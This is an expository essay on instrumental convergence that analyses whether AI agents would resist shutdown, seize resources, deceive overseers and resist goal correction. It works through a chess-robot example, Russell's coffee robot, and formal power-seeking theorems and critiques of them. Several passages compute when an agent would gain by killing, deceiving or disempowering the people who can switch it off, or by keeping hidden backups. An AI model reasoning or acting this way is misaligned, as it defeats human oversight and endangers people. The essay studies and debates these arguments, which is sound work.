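Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will unplug it before it plays any of them. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. Guarding the plug would take time in which it could have won 5 games, but would cut the chance of being unplugged to 1%. It could then expect 0.99 × 995 wins, or about 985, so it guards the plug. It would do so even if guarding took time in which it could have won 90 games.

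The remaining 1% risk still lowers the robot's expected total by about 10 wins. If it could remove that risk by permanently stopping the person who keeps trying to unplug it, and lose fewer than 10 games by doing so, the rule would select that action as well. Omohundro also lists milder precautions, such as tougher hardware, backups, copies in several places, and defences against intruders and deception.

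The calculation works only if being unplugged is among the outcomes the machine considers. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues against expecting a survival drive in real AI systems. A reader commenting on Human Progress quotes his observation that no chess engine resists being switched off just as it is about to deliver mate. Boudry is right about chess engines, because they rank only board positions.

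Staying on must also help the machine achieve its goal. Boudry gives the example of an intelligent drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up. One reader answered that the drone still has to survive until it gets there. The reader is right if the drone maximises the probability of destroying the target, and such a drone has a reason to resist a recall in mid-flight. Boudry replied that a real drone would accept the recall because its engineers make its goal conditional on outside control. That is a different goal, and obeying a recall does not make the drone any less likely to achieve it.

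How strongly an agent protects itself also depends on whose success its goal includes. The chess robot's utility function might count only games won by the original program on its original hardware, or it might also count games won by improved versions, copies, or any chess player. If copies' wins count, losing one machine matters less. Bostrom notes that software agents may be able to change bodies or duplicate themselves easily, so they might care little about the survival of a particular machine.

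If the goal counts wins by any player, the drive can reverse. Suppose the robot's owners would replace it with a better player that would win 1,200 games. Without a guard on the plug, the expected total is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 1,020. With a guard, it is 0.99 × 995 + 0.01 × 1,200, or about 997. Guarding the plug therefore lowers the expected total, and the robot would do best to ask its owners to unplug it at once, for a total of 1,200.

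Omohundro accepts this case, but thinks an agent will usually be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. If the robot suspects that the new machine might play checkers instead and win no chess games, it should step aside only when it is more than about 83% sure the machine will play chess, since 0.83 × 1,200 is roughly 1,000.

### Resource acquisition

The chess robot gets more computing power or money as long as the expected gain in wins is greater than the cost.

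Suppose the robot could win 8 games in the time it takes to set up an extra computer. The first extra computer adds 40 wins, and each further one adds half as many as the one before. The robot sets up three, because the fourth would add only 5 wins. If better technology shortens the setup to the time it takes to win 1 game, the robot sets up six. An agent can therefore keep acquiring resources as they become easier to acquire, even when each new one is worth much less than the last.

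Bostrom expects that a superintelligence without rivals would need far less effort to acquire more resources. Once it could build a spacecraft that copies itself from the material it finds, it could reach a large part of the universe by building just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the distant resources to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it. An agent that gives less weight to the far future would not necessarily stop expanding, because it discounts both the benefit of a probe launched in 100 million years and the effort of launching it by the same factor.

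Resources are also worth more if the agent gets them early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Omohundro therefore expects agents to explore and to try to reach new resources before others do.

An agent can get resources without stealing, by trading for them or by inventing a better solar panel. The derivation implies that it will choose whichever method best serves its own goal. The chess robot's robberies therefore also depend on premise 2, because its goal leaves out the harm to its victims.

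An agent has no drive to acquire resources when getting them would take more than they are worth to it. Bostrom mentions agents that lack the technology to gather or use resources efficiently, and latecomers whose equally powerful rivals already hold everything within reach. He concedes that nobody fully understands how the argument changes for an agent that thinks it may have such rivals. An agent's goal can also directly oppose acquisition, as in the example from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

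### Efficiency

An agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits for as long as it operates. If the chess robot spends 10 games' worth of time on a better search algorithm that adds 3 wins per 100 games, it gains about 30 wins over the next 1,000 games. The improvement is worthwhile, and the sooner the robot makes it, the better. But a robot with only 200 games left would gain about 6 wins and should keep the old algorithm. The drive therefore depends on enough future use to make up for the resources spent.

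For dividing resources among the parts of a system, Omohundro derives a rule that he calls the *resource-balance principle*. Two programs share a fixed amount of memory S, and the agent wants to minimise their total running time. If the first program gets s, the total is

T₁(s) + T₂(S − s)

where T₁ and T₂ are the running times of the two programs. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s). At the best split, in other words, one more unit of memory would speed up either program by the same amount. If it would help one program more, the agent should move memory there from the other.

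Suppose two programs share 30 units of memory. If the first gets s units, it takes 100/s seconds and the second takes 400/(30 − s) seconds. An even split takes about 33.3 seconds in total, and an extra unit would then save the second program four times as much time as the first. The total is lowest, at 30 seconds, when the first program gets 10 units and the second gets 20. At that point, an extra unit would save either program about one second.

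Omohundro applies the principle to much more than computer memory. A body should divide space between the heart and lungs so that a little more would be equally useful to either. An agent should store in full any memory that might be vital, such as a lesson about tigers, and compress or discard those it will probably never need.

The principle relies on diminishing returns. If two research projects each yield the square of the money they receive, dividing 10 units equally yields 25 + 25 = 50, while giving everything to one yields 100. The even split equalizes marginal returns but produces the lowest total of any split.

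The drive for efficiency can also lead an agent to limit or reduce its own intelligence. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI with access to reliable expert advice might likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom thinks an agent has the strongest reason to improve its intelligence if it has fairly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, then use that lead to shape the future.

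### Creativity

The fourth drive in the 2007 list is to look for new ways of gaining utility. Suppose the chess robot could spend 2 games' worth of time searching for a new training method, with a 1% chance of finding one that adds 500 wins. The search is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5 wins on average, which is more than the robot could win in those 2 games, so it searches.

The drive requires a goal that leaves room for improvement. If the robot wanted only 1,000 wins and was already certain to get them, a new method would have no value to it. Omohundro expects the drive to be strongest when goals are open-ended.

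He also hopes it could produce some of the things people value most, such as music, love and poetry. The derivation gives little support for this, because it shows only that an agent will look for new means to its goal. To a chess-playing agent, a new way to cheat is as good as a new opening if both produce the same number of wins that count.

### When the drives favour peace

The drives can also give agents reasons to cooperate. Fighting uses up resources, so when neither of two agents can take over the other, both gain from an agreement to keep the peace.

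A weaker agent may be able to make conquest unprofitable. Omohundro proposes "energy encryption", in which the agent stores its energy in a scrambled form that only it can unscramble, and throws away the key if attacked. Suppose a stronger agent wants 100 units of this energy, and would use up 30 units in a raid or pay 50 to buy it. Without encryption, raiding leaves the stronger agent 70 units ahead and buying only 50. With encryption, raiding leaves it 30 units behind, while buying still leaves it 50 ahead.

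Laws can work in a similar way. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro argued that even agents with no moral sense will behave if society reliably punishes misbehavior by more than they hope to gain from it. But all these reasons to cooperate depend on circumstances. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi cooperates with people as long as that yields more digits than destroying them would. The formal models cover whether people could offer such an agent enough to make trade worthwhile.

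### Does a machine need to evolve a wish to survive?

Many scientists reject premise 4 because they think the wish to survive comes from evolution, and machines did not evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book, he argues that human reasoning comes with goals like dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. He says a designed machine could as easily resemble the shmoos of an American comic strip, who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

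The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made the same case in their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They add that intelligence and dominance do not go together even among animals. Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent and live largely solitary lives, and the females do not seek dominance.

There is good reason not to assume that an intelligent machine will value survival or power for its own sake, but a chess robot will guard its plug even if it doesn't value survival at all. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to the observation that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try to stay on. Even a shmoo whose goal is to feed people has a reason to escape from wolves, because it can't feed people if the wolves eat it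 first.

In a Facebook discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun and Zador with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in its small world might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the human will switch it off.

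Zador objected that in the real world, attacking people is dangerous for the robot because they may retaliate. This danger can outweigh a small risk of being switched off. If there is a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off, the robot has a 99% chance of getting the coffee by leaving the human alone. Pressing the button is better only if the chance that it leads to the robot's destruction is below 1%. Zador also suggested that a very powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anybody. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

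Russell's example shows that self-protection doesn't require an instinct, but it doesn't show how often self-protection is a machine's best option in a world with police, locked doors and other machines.

LeCun also replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct, and it makes the robot unlike animals, which keep trying to survive even when they have nothing in particular to do. But it is less reassuring for goals without an end point, such as winning as many games as possible. He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, which is not true of an expected-utility agent. The chess robot has no built-in goal of staying on, but if it were unplugged, it would win none of the 1,000 games it otherwise expects to win.

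Most of LeCun's other answers concern different premises. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new safeguards when problems appeared. He thus granted that a badly specified goal would be dangerous, but denied that designers would write one or be unable to correct it. He cited Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as evidence that companies do correct their objectives. Russell took the same episode as evidence that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both are right about Facebook, and its system did not resist the change.

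In a newer version of the objection, Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and come with a deep impulse to survive, from the narrow, context-dependent targets of programmed systems. The agent in Omohundro's argument fits neither description, since it pursues one goal in every context but has no impulse to survive. In his exchange with readers, Boudry agrees that people could design a system with long-term plans and stable goals of this kind, but denies that one would appear automatically once machines became intelligent enough. Omohundro's derivation is compatible with this view because it starts with an agent that already has such a goal.

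Machines might also acquire a survival drive by evolving. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the study stresses that evolution tends to produce selfish actors. Boudry answers in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He accepts that selection in the wild could eventually produce an instinct for self-preservation, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. An evolved drive could be harder to remove than the chess robot's, because it would persist even if the machine had finished its task or a better player offered to replace it.

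In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) wrote that both sides of the 2019 debate had missed the main question. He thought they should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training would teach a machine to seek it, given a particular environment and some view of which goals the machine might have.

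## What the mathematical models of the drives prove

The informal derivations identify which means serve a particular goal, such as winning chess games. They leave open how many other goals would favour the same means and what the world must be like for the reasoning to hold. Since 2016, several researchers have tried to answer these questions by proving theorems about simplified agents in simplified worlds.

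### Regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked when a powerful agent would leave part of the world alone. The universe in their model is a set of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, such as energy, a technology or a spacecraft. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states. It knows what every action will do and chooses the best plan its resources allow.

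An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to all the region's states. It then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere. The theorems concern regions that contain a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions that returns more resources than it uses. Solar panels, for example, eventually produce more energy than it takes to build them.

Suppose the agent's best plan leaves enough resources unused to start a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent. By Theorem 1, some equally good plan includes the cheap lunch, so the agent's indifference does not protect the region. By Theorem 2, if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region. By Theorem 3, even if the agent cares about the region a little, every best plan still takes resources from it if the gain elsewhere is greater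 than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into a useless X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much the agent values the region each 1 is in.

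Suppose people live in region h, which has four bits. Elsewhere there are four 0s, and the agent scores a point for each 0 it turns into a 1. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves h alone, it must burn two of the 0s to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2 points. If it burns the four bits in h instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s and score 4 points, so an agent that is indifferent to h will burn it.

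The agent gains 2 by burning h, so under Theorem 3 it still takes energy from h if it values h at less than 2. Suppose the four bits in h are all 1s. If the agent values each at 0.4, burning them loses 1.6, so it burns them. If it values each at 0.6, burning them would lose 2.4, so it leaves them alone.

In that last case, h is safe only because it is already in the state the agent wants. Suppose the people there like their bits in the order 0, 1, 0, 1. The agent will destroy this pattern however much weight it gives to 1s in h. If it gives them no weight, it burns all four bits, and if it gives them any positive weight, it still will not leave both 0s in place, because it could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1.

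The proofs are easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. In the model, the agent finds the best plan without effort, whereas a real machine might never find it. The agent's utility depends only on final states, so the way it gets resources cannot in itself count against a plan. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so a modeller must add a special rule to include its destruction.

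The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with richer supplies elsewhere, Earth is safe from an indifferent agent only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their conclusion follows in the model because the agent can act in every region at every step. A real machine with one spacecraft might have to choose between Earth and the asteroids, at least for a while.

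### Trade and ethics

Mark Waser and the AI writer J. Storrs Hall expected cooperation instead. Waser thought that AI would gradually become ethical because cooperation and trade help with almost any goal. Hall, who stressed the gains from trade, wrote in 2007 that "ethics and science are the same thing" in a surprisingly strong sense.

The model allows trade, since trading is one more action with a result. Suppose the people in h offer the agent the energy from two of their bits if it leaves the other two alone. With those two units, the agent can burn one of its own 0s and turn the remaining three into 1s, scoring 3. That is more than the 2 it gets by ignoring h but less than the 4 it gets by taking everything. Now suppose the people can resist, and overcoming them takes three units of energy. Seizing h then leaves only one unit, for a score of 2, so the agent does best to trade.

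Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that Waser is right as long as trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. They find that assumption reasonable only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent that no one could stop from rearranging the human region would do so if this yielded more than trade.

Hall's argument draws on comparative advantage, the principle that a country which is better at making everything can still gain by trading with a less productive one. But the principle compares trade only with no trade, not with seizing the other country's land and factories. People who keep producing useful things are worth more to a machine than a stock of energy it can burn once, so trade might last a long time. It would end when the machine could use the same land more productively without people.

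Waser and Hall's argument is stronger in a world with many machines of similar power. An agent that robs people there may lose the trust of other machines, or provoke them into defending a system of law they all rely on. The model represents other agents only as part of how a region responds, so it does not show what would happen in such a world. Any such peace would depend on a balance of power, and could end if one agent became much more powerful than the others.

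### Keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out what an agent with a given utility function would do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead tried to show what would be optimal for most goals.

The models use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it between them. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent's total is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest total.

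"Most" is defined by counting the ways a reward function's numbers can be reassigned to the states. An action *tends to be optimal* compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the other.

Suppose an agent maximizes only its long-run average reward, and it can either shut down or enter a room and settle permanently in state A or state B. Shutdown, A and B have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and the agent enters the room in the other four. If the room had 99 permanent states instead of two, and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the possible orders.

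The general theorems replace this count with a condition on the structure of the environment. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures available after the first include a copy of those available after the second, up to a relabelling of states, plus others. Then the first action tends to be optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost gets stuck in a "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

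Turner and colleagues also give a formal definition of power, as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals from a given state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s, which the agent can no longer affect. The average covers a range of reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, and one that offers three has a power of 3/4.

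Seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a junction with trains to three towns gives a traveller more choice than a stop with faster trains to two of them, but only people going to the third town should use the junction.

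The theorems concern keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power takes it from others. They also acknowledge that designers do not choose reward functions at random.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the agent need not be optimal. They require instead that its decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its goal or another setting can redirect its choices. If every setting that leads to shutdown corresponds to several others that lead the agent to avoid it, then most settings lead the agent to avoid shutdown, however well or badly the procedure pursues its goals.

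Turner later lost confidence in what the original theorems show about trained systems. In a footnote to a later version of the 2019 paper, which appears on Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, he and his colleagues say they assume that a reward function reasonably describes a trained agent's goals. They call this roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, went further and wrote that thinking of trained agents as reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving such theorems. The mathematics still holds and applies directly to an agent built to maximise a reward function, but an agent that was only trained with rewards may have learned something else.

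### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to close this gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which may differ from the reward its developers used. A goal is *training-compatible* if all the trained agent's actions in the situations it met in training are optimal for that goal.

Several goals can pass this test. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. On those levels, an agent trying to get the coin would behave the same way as one trying to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

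Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. From there, it cannot return to any state it visited in training. They assume that all its rewards are zero or positive, that it gives enough weight to the future, and that it is equally likely to have learned any of the training-compatible goals. Training never tested the rewards of the new states, so a goal remains training-compatible if two of those rewards are swapped.

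Suppose the agent's goal gives shutdown a reward of 10, which it can collect only once, and another state a reward of 3, which it can collect repeatedly. After discounting, the repeated visits are worth about three times a single visit. Shutting down yields 10 and returning yields about 9, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down yields 3 and returning yields about 30, so the agent carries on. If there are n states to which the agent can keep returning, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

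The argument holds only if the rewards are zero or positive. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −5 and the other state has a reward of −2. Three visits to the other state yield −6, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down yields −2 and three visits yield −15, so the agent still shuts down. Designers who penalise an agent for every step could therefore get a different result.

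The assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely is much harder to defend. Thorstad asks the reader to imagine finding somebody's albino snake unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Most people would walk away, and adding more bad options would have little effect on that. If people learned nothing from experience about new situations, someone who had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be as likely to steal an albino snake as to leave it. Like people, trained systems learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new cases.

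The size of the effect depends on how much training favours the intended goal. Suppose training makes a goal that honours shutdown 50 times as likely as each swapped version. With nine swapped versions, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown falls from 90% to 9/59, or about 15%. With 1,000 versions it would be 95%, but only if each additional version added its own share of probability, and Thorstad's example suggests that it would not. Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the simplifying assumptions they want future work to relax. Until someone does, the 90% is not a forecast for any real system. CoinRun still shows that training can leave the wrong goal in place. Thorstad accepts that agents might behave badly if their training includes few shutdown requests, but points out that this would be a finding about training and does not follow from the theorem.

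### The shutdown button

Thornley's shutdown theorem of 2024 does not average over goals. It concerns an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to bring it about. As Thorstad restates the theorem, it has six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
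- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a result it likes more.
- If it is indifferent between two results, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.
- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

Such an agent will try to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers the future in which nobody does, and will try to get somebody to press it if it prefers the future in which somebody does. The chess robot had the first preference when it guarded its plug, and the second when it wanted its owners to replace it with a better player.

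The last assumption also means that the agent gives up nothing it values by interfering. In practice, preventing a press takes effort, and an agent with a weak preference may not try. The theorem does not assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the agent need not maximise expected utility. If it has no preference between the two futures, the theorem does not predict interference. For this reason, some researchers train agents to be neutral about how long they run.

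Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting if nobody objected, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. A request could affect a machine by giving it evidence that carrying on may be dangerous and, if it cares about people's wishes, a reason to comply.

Suppose an agent values the future at 100 if its shutdown button is not pressed and at 20 if it is, so it would normally try to prevent a press. A shutdown request then convinces it that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000. The future without a press is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is less than 20, so the agent accepts shutdown. This works only if the disaster is bad by the agent's own standards. A request might convince the chess robot that it is about to hurt someone, but this would not change the number of games it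 expects to win. Thorstad notes that defenders of the argument could assume that the agent doesn't care about hurting people, but says they would then need to justify that assumption. For a formal agent, the justification would have to come from premise 2, with a specification that leaves people out.

An agent's concern for people may not stop it from controlling some of them. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that wants people to be well off and regards its goal as settled, so it does not expect their interventions to correct its mistakes. Killing people would defeat its goal, but controlling the few who can switch it off might not. Suppose it aims to maximize the total welfare of eight billion people, each of whom counts for at most 1 unit, and ten of them can switch it off. Deceiving those ten lowers the total by at most 10 units if the harm stops with them. If losing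 the agent would lower the total by 80 million units and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the ten will switch it off, the deception saves 80,000 units on average.

An agent that thought the overseers might be right would have a reason to keep the switch working. Thorstad describes this kind of agent. Clark describes one that has stopped learning from people, but does not claim to know how common such agents will be.

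### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues, like Krakovna and Kramar, model shutdown as a single state. The count of goals depends heavily on this choice.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 98 states in the earlier example with states A and B. Dreamland then contains the highest of the hundred rewards in 98% of the reassignments, so most reward functions favour going there and harming nobody.

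If this result is right, designers can solve the problem easily by offering agents a Dreamland. But it may be wrong, most likely because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 50 sheep and 51, and would value all the states in Dreamland about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second answer, but it also undermines the original count, because the number of states in a model would then be a poor guide to what an agent will prefer. This objection to counting states does not affect the informal case of the chess robot. The robot's reason to stay out of Dreamland comes from its particular goal, since it wins no games there, however large Dreamland is.

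Thorstad also questions the relevance of the reassignments to a real agent, which maximises its own reward function, not a rearranged one. The count might matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the others. Thorstad compares this with a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most rearrangements criminal, but does not make an ordinary person any more likely to have criminal values. Upbringing shaped the person's values, much as training shapes a machine's. The count would be informative only if training were so weak or so badly aimed that it resembled a random draw.

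In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds only modest results even if an agent's desires are chosen at random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who pursues such desires rationally. She is biased toward leaving less to chance, avoiding changes to her desires, and making choices that give her more choices later. Gallow explains in comments on the paper that a "bias" means only that Sia makes such a choice more often than if she picked among her options at random. With ten options, a probability of 11% would count.

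Sia has no such bias towards survival. Clark reports Gallow's conclusion that we should think her no more likely than not to choose what promotes her own survival. Sia can have desires about worlds in which she has died or never existed, so her death is not automatically a failure. Her death also leaves open a great many possible futures for everyone else, unlike death in Pac-Man, which leads to a single "game over" state.

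Another weakness of the random draw in Gallow's model is that how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes any other. But someone who wants to save whales will like a world with 10,000 whales almost as much as one with 10,001. Related preferences like these could strengthen or weaken the biases, depending on what the preferences are about.

Clark answers Gallow without assuming that goals are drawn at random. If a goal takes time to achieve and the agent has to be there to achieve it, an early shutdown makes success less likely. This argument works for such goals, including the chess robot's. Clark concedes that it establishes only the direction of the incentive, and that nobody can predict that an agent will act on the incentive without knowing its size.

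### When power predicts behaviour

Some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful. Gallow points out that if power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, more of it is bound to help. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney looked for a definition that does not mention the agent's goals but still helps predict its choices. The paper replies partly to Gallow and partly to Thorstad's working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024).

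Tarsney considers an expected-utility maximiser facing a series of choices. From each position it might reach, it can bring about a particular set of lotteries over final outcomes. Its utility function is random, under three conditions: no outcome is favoured over another in advance, every range of utility functions has some chance of occurring, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney compares two positions, S and T, using four definitions of power.

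| S gives more power than T if it offers | A random agent that must choose between S and T |
|---|---|
| all of T's lotteries and some others | is more likely to choose S |
| all of T's lotteries, with room to adjust each one in every direction | almost certainly chooses S |
| a relabelled copy of T's lotteries and some others | is at least as likely to choose S |
| a relabelled copy of T's lotteries, with room to adjust each one in every direction | is more likely to choose S |

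Survival gives more power under the first definition if a surviving agent could always produce the same results as its destruction by doing nothing. Information also gives more power if the agent gives up nothing to get it, since the agent can ignore it. Money and energy come closest to meeting the second definition, because they help with almost everything. If S gives more power than T in this second sense, a randomly chosen agent will almost certainly risk a worse outcome to reach S instead of T, provided the risk is small enough.

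In practice, the futures available from one position rarely include all those available from another. For example, a robot that fights off its owners gains some possible futures but loses those in which they trust it. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof compares agents that are easy to please with agents that are hard to please. Both face four possible outcomes. Position S lets an agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position T lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 from S and 5/6 from T, so it chooses S. An agent that is hard to please assigns a utility of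 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. Its expected utility is 1/3 from S and 1/2 from T, so it chooses T. Determining which position gives more useful power therefore requires knowing which type of agent is more common.

The ranking is much clearer for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, and a position close to absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects power to be most useful for predicting a machine's behaviour when the machine has a real chance of controlling nearly everything. It may be of very little use when many agents compete and seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options.

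An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also try to take it from others.

### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

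Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that power would help with many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third supports the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's survival, and it is much stronger than the others. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

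An agent with mixed goals may likewise find power useful and still reject what it would have to do to get it. We can't predict that it will disempower humanity without knowing how much weight it gives to everything else it cares about. It might do so because it gives human control far too little weight, or because it values something else so highly, and can get so much of it, that the total outweighs even a reasonable concern for people. Thorstad thinks ordinary imperfections in an agent's goals do not show that either will happen. For example, a machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goal, but that is no reason to fear it.

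This argument is persuasive about green tea, but small errors in weights can be harmful in other cases. In the earlier budget example, the goal simply added up three goods, and undervaluing one of them by 1% cut it to its minimum.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not provide the weights either. Thorstad observes that avoiding shutdown usually enters the argument later, as an answer to people who say we could switch off a dangerous machine. It does not show that the machine would be dangerous, since an agent could resist shutdown to keep saving whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that resisting shutdown leads to accumulating resources, but Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

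Theorem 3 of Benson-Tilsen and Soares comes closest to supplying the missing step, because it compares what the agent gains by taking resources with how much it values the place it takes them from. In the Bit Universe, the gain was small because h contained only four bits and the people there could not interfere with anything else. If they could switch the agent off, stopping them would also protect everything it hoped to do elsewhere. Suppose the agent's plans elsewhere are worth a million units to it and there is a one in 1,000 chance that people will switch it off. Removing their control is then worth 1,000 units, and an agent that values their control at less than that has a reason to remove it.

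But the agent may have milder ways to protect itself. If a hidden backup cuts the chance of a successful shutdown to one in a million, the expected loss from shutdown falls to only one unit. An agent that values people's control at two units would then make the backup and leave the people alone, but it would still have avoided shutdown.

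## Goal preservation when an agent rewrites itself

Most of the theorems about the drives treat an agent's goal as fixed. But a self-improving agent can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, so it has to decide whether to keep its goal. According to premise 5, it will keep the goal, along with any mistake in it.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose the chess robot's owners discover that it steals, and they want to add a penalty for theft to its goal. The robot expects to win 1,000 more games with its present goal. With the penalty, it would have to earn its money honestly and would win 700. It judges both futures by its present utility function, which counts only games won, so the correction means 300 fewer wins. The robot therefore resists unless resisting would reduce its wins by more than 300. The corrected robot would prefer its honest life, but the present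 robot gives no weight to that preference.

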